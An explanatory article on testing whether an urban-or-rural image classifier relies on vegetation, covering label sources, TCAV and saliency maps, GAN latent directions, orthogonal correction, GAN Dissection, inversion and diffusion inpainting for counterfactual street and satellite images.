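# Testing what drives an urban-or-rural image classifier with generated counterfactual images

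## What would it mean for vegetation to drive an urban-or-rural decision?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers collect labeled pictures and adjust the program's internal numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, until its answers match most of the labels, rather than writing rules for the categories by hand. Any visual property that improves the match can shape the answers, including ones the developers never considered. A classifier that separates urban from rural photographs might rely on buildings, road surfaces, vegetation, or something as incidental as the season in which the rural photographs were taken. High accuracy does not show which of these it uses. One way to test whether it relies on vegetation is to make a second version of a photograph in which only the vegetation differs and compare the classifier's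 two answers. Image generators, models that produce realistic pictures, can make these second versions.

Suppose a planning office uses a classifier to label street photographs as urban or rural. The classifier gives each photograph a rural score, which is the probability it assigns to the label "rural". The office files a photograph as rural if its score is above 0.5 and as urban otherwise. One photograph, which shows a two-lane road, low houses and a row of mature trees, has a rural score of 0.81. Someone at the office suspects that the trees are the reason for the high score.

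That suspicion is about a concept, meaning a property of an image that people can name, such as vegetation, tall buildings or a paved road. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for objects such as cars and bicycles, and for more abstract properties such as night time. It distinguishes concepts from individual pixels, which have colour values but mean little to a person on their own.

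### Where urban and rural labels come from

Much of the research on street photographs labels them using information from outside the picture. *City-Wide Perceptions of Neighbourhood Quality using Street View Images* (2022) describes the usual method, in which researchers take an outcome for a whole area, such as a census figure, assign it to the images from that area and train a model to predict it. In *Streetify* (2019), the researchers classified streets by hand, picked random points along them and downloaded two Google Street View photographs per point, one angled left and one right. They gave both photographs the street's label, so a photograph of a hedge would have the same label as a photograph of the shopfronts opposite.

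The official criteria for "urban" and "rural" are mostly about population. *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), from the United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), describes the standard behind UN DESA's international figures, the Degree of Urbanization. It divides land into cells of one square kilometre. A city is a cluster of adjoining cells with at least 1,500 inhabitants per square kilometre and at least 50,000 inhabitants in total. Towns and semi-dense areas, which include suburbs, need at least 300 inhabitants per square kilometre and 5,000 in total. Everything else is rural. None of these thresholds includes vegetation. Buildings affect the classification indirectly, because the population grid spreads census counts over the cells partly according to the built-up surface that satellites detect.

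National definitions vary more. By UN DESA's count, 161 countries use administrative criteria, 117 use population size or density, and 84 consider infrastructure such as paved streets and water systems; many combine several criteria. UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025 Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that in Central and Southern Asia the national category "urban" often includes cities but not towns. The same street photograph from an Indian town could therefore be rural under the national definition and urban under the international one.

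Other labels do come from people looking at pictures. Galdo, Li and Rama, in *Identifying Urban Areas by Combining Human Judgment and Machine Learning*, had people judge from Google images whether a sample of Indian cities, towns and villages was urban or rural in practice. The four groups of assessors differed in how well they knew India and urban issues. An assessor may well take fields and trees as signs of the countryside, in which case greenery has influenced the label itself.

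Two sets of urban and rural labels for the same places can disagree considerably, as a recent map of Africa shows. In *A high resolution urban and rural settlement map of Africa*, Kakooei, Bailie and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on satellite images and night-time lights to classify each 10-metre pixel of the continent as urban, rural or outside any settlement. For the training labels, they took the pixels that an existing land-cover map marks as built-up and labelled each one urban or rural according to a one-kilometre grid of population density and settlement size. They then checked the finished map against household surveys whose urban and rural labels national governments had set. The map and surveys agreed at about 65% of the points, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The training labels agreed less well with the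 surveys, with a kappa of 0.25. Some of the mismatch arises because the surveys' published coordinates are shifted by up to five kilometres to protect privacy. Some probably arises because not all governments define urban and rural as the grid does.

### When vegetation is a shortcut

A label that ignores vegetation can still go with vegetation. The two come apart in places that are easy to picture:

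- A leafy suburb with 2,000 residents per square kilometre, inside a city of half a million, belongs to the city under the UN standard, however many trees line its streets.
- A desert village of 400 people is rural, and a photograph of its main street may not contain a single plant.
- Farmland after ploughing is rural and brown.

A classifier that relied only on greenery would misclassify all three. It might still do well on average in a region and season where the countryside is green and the cities are not.

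*Recognition of Urbanized Areas in UAV-Derived Very-High-Resolution Visible-Light Imagery* (2026) tests almost exactly this rule on drone images. The researchers computed vegetation indices, which are simple formulas on a pixel's colour values, and used a threshold to separate urbanised from non-urbanised ground. The best index reached about 87% accuracy, against about 96% for neural networks. But about 87% of the ground was non-urbanised, so a program that always answered "non-urbanised" would have matched the best index. This makes the rule's performance harder to judge than the accuracies suggest, so the researchers also reported the Matthews correlation coefficient. The threshold rule is still useful for the present question because anyone can see what it depends on, which isn't possible with the more accurate neural networks.

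If the planning office's labels come from population density, a classifier that relies on trees is using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the label means. The office may not notice for years if new photographs resemble the old ones, but the classifier will start making errors when the office uses it on photographs from a drier region or from winter.

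Suppose instead that the office had asked annotators whether each street looks rural, and that the annotators judged largely by the trees. A classifier that relied on vegetation would then be faithful to the label, and any fault would lie with a user who took the rural score for a measure of population. Reliance on vegetation is therefore a fault only relative to what the label is supposed to mean. Kakooei and colleagues write that a small settlement amid cropland or vegetation is more likely to be classified as rural, and they count this use of context as a strength. People could reasonably disagree about that. For a user who wants the UN categories, it could be a weakness, because a compact farm town of 6,000 people falls on the urban side of those thresholds regardless of what grows around it. The paper's evaluation cannot show how strong the effect is, because it measures agreement with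 survey labels, not how the map responds when vegetation changes.

### Correlation, representation and dependence

"Vegetation drives the classifier" can mean that vegetation correlates with the label, that the classifier represents vegetation internally, or that changing the vegetation changes the score. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

Correlation is the easiest to find and the least informative. Suppose the office has 1,000 photographs, half rural and half urban, with trees in 400 of the rural ones and 100 of the urban ones. Suppose its classifier uses only the buildings, and gives 0.9 to every rural photograph and 0.1 to every urban one. The average rural score is then 0.74 among photographs with trees and 0.26 among those without, a gap of 0.48, but removing every tree would not change any score. In an example from Goyal and colleagues, cars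 and bicycles have a correlation of 0.8 in the training images, but the classifier has learned to recognise bicycles without using cars. Editing out the cars hardly changes the "bicycle" score, but a method based on correlations would still identify cars as an explanation.

A network represents vegetation if its activations, the numbers each layer computes between the pixels and the score, carry information about whether the photograph contains vegetation. A network can carry this information without using it, so *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) treats whether a network represents a concept and whether it uses that concept for its prediction as separate questions.

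The office wants to know about dependence, meaning whether the rural score changes when the vegetation changes and everything else stays the same. Dependence requires some trace of vegetation in the activations, because identical activations give identical scores, but the activations can contain that trace without the score depending on it. Dependence does not require vegetation to correlate with the label in the test photographs. A classifier that learned from other photographs to treat trees as a sign of countryside would still respond to trees in a test set where they are equally common in town and country, and it would make more mistakes there.

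### What heatmaps and concept activation vectors show

A heatmap colours the parts of one photograph by their importance for the classifier's answer. The simplest kind, the saliency map, shows how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Other kinds, such as Grad-CAM, use a layer inside the network and produce a coarser map of regions. Suppose the treetops light up in the office's photograph. Nicolson and colleagues point out that even a faithful saliency map shows where the model focused, not what it focused on. The bright patch could reflect a response to leaves, to the colour green, or to the absence of a taller building against the sky. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, list further limits. Each map covers one picture, so a person has to inspect many maps to draw a conclusion about a whole class, and the user cannot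 choose which concept a map picks up. They also cite work in which networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks. A map that looks much the same for an untrained network is weak evidence of what a trained one has learned. Saliency maps also don't measure the effect of removing a tree, since they only give rates of change for single pixels.

Kim and colleagues proposed to test concepts that the user chooses, with a method called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. It starts from examples. The office would gather photographs full of vegetation (Kim and colleagues used as few as 30 images in some experiments) and a set of random photographs, run both sets through the classifier and record the activations at one layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary is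 the concept activation vector, v, which points from "random" towards "vegetation". For each rural photograph x, the office computes

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the activations at that layer and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into a raw score for "rural". S(x) is positive if a very small step along v raises that raw score. The TCAV score is the share of rural photographs for which S(x) is positive. Since even a random set of images yields some vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep only concepts whose TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5.

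TCAV comes closer than a heatmap to measuring dependence, because it relates a change in a concept to a change in the classifier's output. But TCAV makes the concept change in the activations, and that change may not correspond to any photograph. The score also counts only the direction of each response, so a score of 1.0 means that the output changed in the same direction for every rural photograph, possibly by a negligible amount.

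A more serious problem is that v may not represent vegetation alone. Nicolson and colleagues generated images of simple shapes in which only triangles could be red, and found that the concept "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles". Yet the network recognised the striped triangles in all 2,374 test images that contained them, so it probably did not use redness. Instead, the vector for red overlapped with the vector for triangle. Goyal and colleagues saw a similar failure with coloured bars. In the office's photographs, trees tend to appear with low houses and wide verges, so a vector for vegetation could easily partly represent those too. The result can also depend on the choice of layer. For one class in the shape images, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score at one layer and lower it at another, although both layers clearly encoded the shapes.

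### One scene, two scores

If a classifier depends on a concept, changing that concept should change its output, so the direct test is to change the concept in the picture. This produces a counterfactual image, where one concept has been changed and the rest is meant to stay the same. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises doctors. Ideally, to test whether it depends on gender, one would replace each male doctor with a female doctor in the same clothes and position and see how the output changes. They call this difficult and approximate it with a generative model instead.

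The planning office would ideally compare two images of the two-lane road, one with its trees and one without, keeping the light, houses and tarmac the same. If removing the trees lowers the classifier's rural score from 0.81 to 0.44, the trees made the difference between "rural" and "urban" for that street. If the score falls only to 0.80, the trees had almost no effect there, and the office should look at the low houses instead.

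## How does an image generator come to have a control for vegetation?

To compare a street with and without its trees, the planning office needs a generator that can change the trees without changing the rest of the street. Developers rarely build such a control on purpose. They train the generator to produce realistic images, and someone later discovers that changing its internal numbers in a particular way adds or removes vegetation.

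The generator makes each image from a list of numbers called the latent code, and editing the image usually means changing those numbers. In many of the models described below, the code has 512 numbers, each drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. Each code is a point in the latent space, the set of all possible codes, much as a pair of coordinates is a point on a map. Neighbouring points give similar images. A latent direction is a fixed change to the code that tends to alter one concept in every image. If z is the code of a street and n is a direction that adds vegetation, then z + αn is the code of a greener version of the street. A larger α adds more vegetation, and a negative α removes it.

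### How three kinds of generator turn a code into an image

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks trained together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a photograph and outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code. The computer uses these to draw a random code, and the decoder turns it back into an image. Training rewards copies that resemble the original photograph and penalises codes that stray far from the standard bell curve. The penalty packs the codes closely together, so a point between the codes of two real photographs also tends to give a plausible image. To make a new image, one draws a random code and runs only the decoder. The results are often blurry, because similar codes can stand for photographs that differ in detail and the decoder learns something like their average.

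A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns without an encoder. A generator G turns a random code z into an image, G(z), while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real photographs. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator makes more mistakes, and it doesn't require anyone to label the trees. The generator builds the image through a series of layers, starting on a coarse grid and moving to finer ones, until the last layer outputs colours.

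GANs differ in where the code, z, enters. In Progressive GAN, it enters only at the first layer. In StyleGAN, a small network converts z into a second code, w, which every layer receives (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020, *GANSpace*). A user can therefore change w for some layers and not others.

A latent diffusion model starts from an autoencoder, which compresses each training image into a small grid of numbers. Training adds random noise to these grids, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be subtracted. To make an image, the model starts with a grid of pure noise, removes a little of it at each of several steps, and passes the clean grid to the decoder. A text prompt usually guides every step. The starting noise serves as the latent code, but the prompt usually controls vegetation. One can keep the noise and change "a street with trees" to "a street without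 trees", although the houses may move too. Adding one fixed vector to the noise is less promising, since each number in the grid corresponds to a particular place in the image and trees can stand anywhere.

Most of the research on latent directions has used GANs, whose short codes are easier to search.

### Finding a direction with labels

Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, searched GANs that produce bedrooms, churches, bridges and other scenes. If the planning office had a GAN for street scenes, it could follow the same procedure:

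1. Draw 500,000 random codes and generate an image from each.
2. Run the images through an existing program that scores them for vegetation. Yang and colleagues used one that scores 102 scene attributes.
3. Keep the codes of the 2,000 images with the highest scores and the 2,000 with the lowest.
4. Fit a linear support vector machine to the two groups of codes. This finds a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in a space with many dimensions, that separates the groups with as wide a margin as possible.
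5. Take the vector at right angles to the hyperplane, pointing towards the green side, and scale it to length 1. This is the unit normal, n.
6. Move any code z to z + αn and generate the new image.

Like a concept activation vector, n comes from a linear boundary between examples. But n belongs to the generator rather than the classifier, so the office can move along it and look at the resulting picture.

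The procedure assumes that a straight line is good enough. Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, write this assumption as

f(G(z)) = c (n · z)

where f is the score for the attribute and c is a positive constant. A step of α along n then raises the score by cα, whatever the starting image. They tested the idea on faces, with attributes such as age and eyeglasses. In Progressive GAN, the flat boundaries put more than 95% of held-out clear-cut examples on the right side, but the figure for the remaining images, which included ambiguous ones, was only guaranteed to be above 75%. The approximation also gets worse with distance. Fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given hyperplane, so a long step leads to codes that the generator hardly ever met in training. With large steps, Shen and colleagues' edited faces stopped looking like the same person.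 A street could presumably turn into a different street in the same way.

### Checking that the direction works

A support vector machine will return a boundary for almost any attribute, including one that the generator cannot vary. In Yang and colleagues' bedroom model, even the worst boundary, for "railroad", classified codes with 72.3% accuracy. The scoring program gives slightly different railroad scores to different bedrooms, and the machine fits those differences even though the images contain no railroads.

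Yang and colleagues therefore checked each direction by moving along it and scoring the images again. For K new codes, their measure is

Δs = (1/K) Σ max(F(G(zₖ + αn)) − F(G(zₖ)), 0)

where F is the score for the attribute, zₖ is the k-th code and the sum runs over all K codes. They used K = 1,000 and α = 2. A high Δs means that moving along n tends to raise the attribute's score. For bedrooms, this ranking brought out "wood" and "indoor lighting", which a bedroom can have more or less of. Ranking the attributes by how often they appeared had instead put "no horizon" and "enclosed area" near the top, and those are true of practically every bedroom.

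The measure has a weakness, because the "max" replaces every fall in the score with zero. Suppose a direction raises the vegetation score by 0.2 in half of the images and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The average change is zero, but Δs is 0.1. The office can catch this by also checking the plain average and how many images moved the wrong way. The scoring program F also has faults. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate scorer leads to a poor boundary, and scoring the edited images with F will not expose every such error.

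A scene GAN can vary vegetation. In a model trained on 819,000 photographs of bridges, Yang and colleagues found one direction for vegetation and another for cloud. They moved images along each direction separately and along both at once, and the two edits barely seemed to affect each other.

### Layers for layout, objects and attributes

Applying an edit to only some of StyleGAN's layers can narrow it further. Yang and colleagues used a 14-layer model trained on bedrooms, living rooms and dining rooms. They applied each direction to one group of layers at a time, scored the images again, and asked 20 people which group gave the most suitable edit.

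| Layers, counted from the code | What they mainly control | Share of answers that chose this group |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Layout, such as the viewpoint | 95% |
| 3–6 | Objects, such as a bed or sofa | 90% |
| 7–12 | Attributes, such as lighting or material | 85% |
| 13–14 | Colour scheme | 75% |

Applying the "indoor lighting" direction to every layer also changed objects in the room, but applying it only to the attribute layers increased the lighting and kept the furniture.

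It is less clear which layers control vegetation. The scoring program treats it as an attribute, but a tree is also an object with a position. An edit at layers 7–12 might make a verge lusher but be unable to add a tree, while an edit at layers 3–6 might add the tree but also alter a house. The layer results come from indoor scenes, so the office would have to test both ranges on its own model.

### Finding directions without labels

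With labels, the office can ask for vegetation by name. Härkönen and colleagues took the opposite approach. The computer finds the main ways a generator's images vary, and a person then looks at each one and names it.

They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. For StyleGAN, they converted many random z to w and applied PCA to the results. BigGAN, another GAN, has no w, so they applied PCA to the features that an early layer computes, then used linear regression to find the change in z that went with each component. After restricting the edits to certain layers, they found controls in BigGAN that included one for the lushness of foliage.

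Components found this way often combine several concepts. In a GAN for cars, making a car sportier also changed the background to an open road, while more family-oriented cars appeared in woods or city streets. Härkönen and colleagues suggest this reflects how marketing photographs show cars. They also found edits that had no effect on some images, such as one that added wrinkles to adults but not children. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, confirmed that these edits can be highly entangled, meaning that changing one concept also changes others. They got cleaner edits from independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose coordinates are statistically independent of one another.

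Busy street scenes are harder still. In *Urban-StyleGAN*, Eskandar, Farag and colleagues (2023) applied Härkönen and colleagues' method to a StyleGAN2 model of German streets and found no interpretable directions, because each edit changed several parts of the picture. They then built a generator with a separate sub-network for each of 16 classes, one of which, "greenery", covers vegetation and terrain. Applying PCA to the codes inside each sub-network gave much more local edits, including trees with fewer leaves. However, training requires a map of every image showing which pixels are road, building, greenery and so on. For a planning office with street photographs, this kind of generator is probably a more realistic starting point than an ordinary GAN.

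### Urbanisation and vegetation in a satellite GAN

PCA can also be applied to the generator's weights, which removes the need to draw codes. If a layer multiplies the code by a weight matrix A, a step αu in the code changes the layer's output by αAu, whose squared length is α²uᵀAᵀAu. Among steps of equal length, one along the leading eigenvector of AᵀA changes the output most. Each later eigenvector gives the largest change among steps at right angles to the earlier eigenvectors.

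Kostagiolas, Nicolaou and Panagakis (2022), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Concepts in Satellite Imagery*, did this for a GAN they had trained on 31,500 satellite images in 45 classes, from deserts and meadows to stadiums and overpasses. They moved images along each direction and described what changed. The first direction increased urbanisation, the fifth added roads, and the seventh reduced vegetation on and around existing structures and left almost everything else unchanged.

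The urbanisation direction affected images differently depending on the starting landscape and the size of the step. It could replace vegetation with buildings, sharpen existing buildings, or lower the water level while vegetation grew, so moving an image in this direction did not always reduce its vegetation.

Kourmouli, Kostagiolas and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-preserving Directions for Interpreting the Latent Space of Satellite Image GANs*, searched the same trained model in another way. They linked each of the layer's weight vectors to its 10 nearest neighbours and looked for directions along which linked vectors stay close together. In symbols, they minimised a quantity proportional to

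Σ Wᵢⱼ (u · aᵢ − u · aⱼ)²

where aᵢ and aⱼ are weight vectors and Wᵢⱼ is 1 if they are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A constraint on the scale of u rules out the trivial answer of zero. This gave directions with the same descriptions as before, including urbanisation for the first and vegetation for the seventh. In the examples that Kourmouli and colleagues show, the new edits left fewer artefacts and kept the type of scene better.

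They also tested this indirectly. They edited generated images, gave each one its original's label, and trained a scene classifier with them. If the edits often change the type of scene, many of these labels are wrong and the classifier should be less accurate. On classes with few real training images, the new method gave higher accuracy than PCA in four of five datasets, for example 0.838 against 0.819, and lower accuracy in the fifth. The differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so this is weak support.

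The angles between the two sets of directions matter more for the planning office. The two vegetation directions are about 42° apart, and the two urbanisation directions are about 47° apart. Both vegetation directions appear to a person to reduce vegetation, but they change the code so differently that a classifier might respond differently to the two edits. The office therefore has to choose which vegetation direction to use, and it would be sensible to repeat a test with more than one.

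### Why it is hard to move vegetation alone

It makes sense that urbanisation comes first in the satellite model, because PCA ranks directions by how much variation they capture, and turning a meadow into a housing estate changes buildings, roads, colours and vegetation at once. These features vary together in the training images, so the generator can change them all with a single step.

Someone who wants to remove vegetation could easily pick this direction by mistake, because it often does remove vegetation. If the rural score then fell, the new buildings might be the reason. The seventh direction is a better candidate, but a smaller step in the ranking does not prove that it leaves buildings unchanged. Kostagiolas and colleagues illustrate the seventh direction with example images.

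Labels alone do not solve the problem. Suppose 1,800 of the office's 2,000 greenest images show low houses, but only 300 of its 2,000 least green images do. The support vector machine can then separate the groups partly by the height of the houses, and moving along n will make the houses lower as well as add trees. Shen and colleagues found the same with faces. Age, gender and eyeglasses were correlated about as strongly in Progressive GAN's images as in the real photographs, and their directions pointed partly the same way. As a result, making a woman's face older also made it look more male.

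One remedy is to compare green and bare images that contain similar amounts of building, so that building height no longer helps to separate the two groups. This may leave few examples, since the generator will rarely produce a tower block in a forest.

### Making one direction orthogonal to another

Another remedy is to correct the direction after finding it. Let n₁ be the unit direction for vegetation and n₂ the unit direction for buildings. Their dot product, n₁ · n₂, is the cosine of the angle between them. The corrected direction is

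m = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂

which is n₁ with the part that lies along n₂ taken out. Because n₂ has length 1, m · n₂ = n₁ · n₂ − n₁ · n₂ = 0, so the two are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. If the building score really is proportional to n₂ · z, moving along m does not change it. The technique appeared in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) and then in Shen and colleagues' longer study, where it let them age a face without changing its apparent gender.

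Suppose that n₁ · n₂ = −0.6, because greener scenes tend to have fewer buildings. Then m = n₁ + 0.6n₂, which puts back the buildings that n₁ would have removed. The length of m is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, so the code has to move 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as far to add as much vegetation as before, which is acceptable. The closer the dot product is to 1 or −1, the shorter m becomes and the farther the code has to move. At −0.95, it would have to move about 3.2 times as far, and a step of 2 units would become one of 6.4, which probably leads to distorted images.

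Directions that are orthogonal in the space of codes can still change the same features of an image, because the score may not be proportional to n₂ · z, particularly over long steps. In StyleGAN's w space, Shen and colleagues found almost all their directions already close to orthogonal, so the correction changed very little, yet adding age still tended to add eyeglasses. In the satellite GAN, the seventh direction is orthogonal to the urbanisation direction by construction, since both are eigenvectors of AᵀA, but moving along it could still change the buildings in the picture.

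The correction also covers only the concepts included in it. Correcting for buildings does not correct for road width or season. Correcting for several concepts means subtracting the part of n₁ that lies in the space their directions span, and each added concept leaves a shorter vector.

The office must not take the direction n₂ from the rural score of the classifier it wants to test, because correcting for that direction would remove the changes in the code that move the score. The edited images would then make the classifier look indifferent to vegetation, even if it relied only on vegetation.

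### Switching off the units that draw trees

A different approach leaves the code unchanged and alters the computation that turns it into an image. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) asked whether a GAN contains units responsible for trees. A unit here is one channel of a layer, and it produces a coarse map of numbers covering the whole picture.

Bau and colleagues looked for candidates by enlarging each unit's map to the size of the image and marking where its value was high. They used a separate segmentation program to mark the pixels that show trees, then divided the area where both marks appear by the area where at least one does. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 if the marks coincide and 0 if they never overlap.

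A unit can be active wherever there are trees without helping to draw them, so the next step was to intervene. Bau and colleagues set a group of units to zero, generated the image again, and then did the same with the units forced to a high value. The average causal effect of the group is

δ = E[s(xᵢ)] − E[s(xₐ)]

where xᵢ is the image with the units forced on, xₐ is the image with them off, s marks the tree pixels, and E is the average over images and locations. They could force the units on or off across the whole picture or only at chosen places, which a latent direction does not normally allow.

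A follow-up by Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, measured how well this works on generated pictures of churches. Switching off the 20 units that best matched trees, out of 512 in one layer, removed 53.3% of the tree pixels over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The generator had evidently computed something for the areas the trees covered. In the office's test, an invented wall like this would be a second change besides the missing trees, because the classifier would be responding to a façade that was not visible in the original picture.

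Almost half of the tree pixels survived, so this method thins trees more than it clears them. In the 2018 experiments, switching off 20 units erased most people and curtains from conference rooms but only shrank the tables and chairs. Windows were easier to remove from conference rooms than from bedrooms. Bau and colleagues suspect that an object is hard to remove when nearly every training image contains it. If so, a generator trained on leafy villages might be unable to produce a bare one. Adding objects also has limits. Forcing the door units on produced a door where a building had room for one but not in the sky or on a tree, apparently because later layers suppressed the effect. Forcing tree units on might likewise fail in the middle of a road.

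### What was still in use in 2025 and 2026

The GAN methods above date from 2018 to 2023. Text-guided diffusion models have since become more common for generating and editing images, and users can ask for fewer trees in words. Latent diffusion models still use autoencoders to compress and restore images. Orthogonal correction requires only vectors, so it can be applied to any model in which someone has found directions.

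There is less evidence that people still use the GAN methods themselves. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, still explains GAN Dissection step by step, which shows that researchers remain interested in it but not that people edit images with it. It is unclear how widely people in 2026 used it or searched GANs for new directions. Latent directions still have one practical advantage over prompts for a test like the planning office's. The office can raise α in small, equal steps and apply the same steps to thousands of generated streets, whereas "slightly fewer trees" in a prompt has no fixed size. The office can't apply these steps directly to its own photographs, because a real photograph doesn't come with a latent code.

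## How is vegetation added to or removed from a real photograph?

Before the planning office can move its photograph along a vegetation direction, it needs a latent code from which the generator produces that photograph or something close to it. Finding this code is called inversion. The office could avoid inversion by using a diffusion model to repaint part of the photograph, giving an instruction-based editor a request such as "remove the trees", or cutting and pasting trees in ordinary image software. These methods differ in how well they control the vegetation and how much they change the rest of the street.

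### Finding a code for a photograph

A variational autoencoder's own encoder can supply the code, but a GAN usually has no encoder. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe two ways round this. Developers can train an encoder for the GAN, either together with it or afterwards, while they hold the generator's weights fixed. The encoder then gives a code for any photograph in one pass. Alternatively, they can optimise a code for each photograph separately. The computer starts from some code w, generates the image G(w), compares it with the photograph x and adjusts w to reduce the difference, many times over. A typical measure of the difference is

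L(w) = ‖G(w) − x‖² + λ‖φ(G(w)) − φ(x)‖²

The first term compares pixels. The second compares φ, the activations of a network already trained to recognise images, so a hedge can still match well if its leaves are in slightly different places. The weight of the second term is λ. Optimisation takes much longer than an encoder but usually reproduces the photograph more closely, because it has only one photograph to fit.

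Either way, the result is a reconstruction, the generator's copy of the photograph with no edit applied. The copy is rarely exact, because a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers and a typical StyleGAN code contains only 512. The code cannot record every leaf and road sign, so the generator fills in the missing detail based on its training images. A generator trained on German streets might put German windows on an Indian street.

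Such errors can distort the office's test. Suppose a photograph has a rural score of 0.81, its reconstruction scores 0.70, and the reconstruction with the trees removed scores 0.44. Reconstruction alone lowered the score by 0.11, and removing the trees lowered it by another 0.26. Comparing the edited image with the original photograph would attribute the full drop of 0.37 to the trees, so the office should compare it with the reconstruction instead.

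### Faithful copies and editable copies

Optimising a separate w for each layer can improve a poor reconstruction. StyleGAN normally sends the same w to every layer. In a 14-layer model, using separate ones gives the optimisation 7,168 numbers to adjust instead of 512, which brings the copy closer to the photograph.

The drawback is that the generator was not trained on most of these combinations. The vegetation direction also comes from ordinary codes, so it may not add vegetation when applied to an unusual one. It might smear green over the road or change the houses. If the office instead keeps the code close to those used in training, the direction is more likely to work, but the copy may show a similar street rather than this one.

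Users can choose a point between the two by adding a penalty to L(w) that grows as the code moves away from the average. The most faithful copy may be the hardest to edit, so the office would have to choose the penalty by comparing vegetation edits at several settings, as well as the reconstructions.

### Adding noise and removing it under a new prompt

Diffusion models offer another way in, because they can start from a partly noised version of the photograph itself. Sanguigni, Czerkawski and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Earth Observation Use-Cases*, set out the equations for images. A latent diffusion model applies the same equations to the compressed grid. An edit then goes as follows:

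1. The encoder compresses the photograph into a grid of numbers, z₀.
2. The computer mixes the grid with random noise ε: zₜ = √ᾱₜ z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε. The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises. At ᾱₜ = 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8 times the photograph's grid plus 0.6 times the noise.
3. The network receives the mixture and a new prompt, such as "a two-lane road with low houses", and predicts the noise, ε̂.
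4. The computer subtracts part of the predicted noise: zₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ)(zₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) ε̂) + σₜη. Here αₜ is the ratio of ᾱₜ to ᾱₜ₋₁, and σₜη is a little fresh noise.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until t reaches 0, and the decoder turns the final grid into an image.

If step 2 adds too little noise, the outline of the tree survives and the network is likely to restore the tree, whatever the prompt. If it adds too much, the houses disappear as well. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a middle setting for faces and animals. It multiplies the photograph's grid by 0.6, adds 0.4 times the noise and takes 20 steps back to a clean image. It also steers those steps with the classifier's gradient, because the goal is an image that changes the label. The office would leave out this steering because it wants to choose the change itself.

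A mask protects the rest of the picture. Let M be 1 where the model may paint and 0 everywhere else. After each step, the computer keeps the new grid only inside the mask and puts back the original outside it, with the amount of noise that belongs to that step:

zₜ₋₁ ← M · zₜ₋₁ + (1 − M) · zₜ₋₁(original)

The network therefore has the real surroundings available throughout, which helps it continue a kerb or roofline into the painted area. This technique, called RePaint, works with an ordinary diffusion model. Sanguigni and colleagues also describe a version in which the network receives the known part of the picture and the mask as extra inputs. That version requires a specially trained network, but the training can focus directly on filling gaps.

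The finished image may differ from the photograph even outside the mask, because the whole grid goes through the decoder. Zeng and colleagues prevent this by pasting the original pixels back outside the editable area. When they omitted this step for edits to smiles, the mean squared error outside that area was 0.011 instead of zero. They attribute the error to the autoencoder, but their method also noises and denoises the background, which may have contributed. They acknowledge that pasting does not guarantee a clean join at the mask's edge.

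### A mask, a caption or an instruction

To remove the trees from the street photograph with masked inpainting, a user marks them and describes what should replace them, such as "low houses under a grey sky". Sanguigni and colleagues masked a car park in a satellite image of Vienna and had an off-the-shelf version of Stable Diffusion replace it with a pedestrian area with trees. They also turned a car park in Austin into a large swimming pool.

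The Vienna edit would be a poor test of vegetation because it adds trees but also removes the cars and tarmac, so a rise in the rural score could come from either change. The office should mask only the strips between the rows of parking bays and ask for trees there. The same problem affects an example in Sun, Liang and colleagues (2026), *Envisioning global urban development with satellite imagery and generative AI*, where an industrial building in Phoenix becomes houses and trees. Sun and colleagues asked 42 urban experts to rate real and generated images without knowing which was which, and found no statistically significant difference in ratings between the redeveloped areas and the originals. This is some evidence that inpainted satellite images can look realistic, but it doesn't show whether only the vegetation changed.

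Editing by caption requires no mask. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one model to caption a photograph, another to change a single part of the caption, and a diffusion model to edit the photograph to match. In one example, when "green leaves" was changed to "orange leaves" in the caption of a picture of a monkey in a tree, the classifier's answer changed from "howler monkey" to "gorilla". To remove trees, the office would delete "and a row of mature trees" from its caption; to add them, it would insert "with trees between the parking bays" into the caption of a satellite image.

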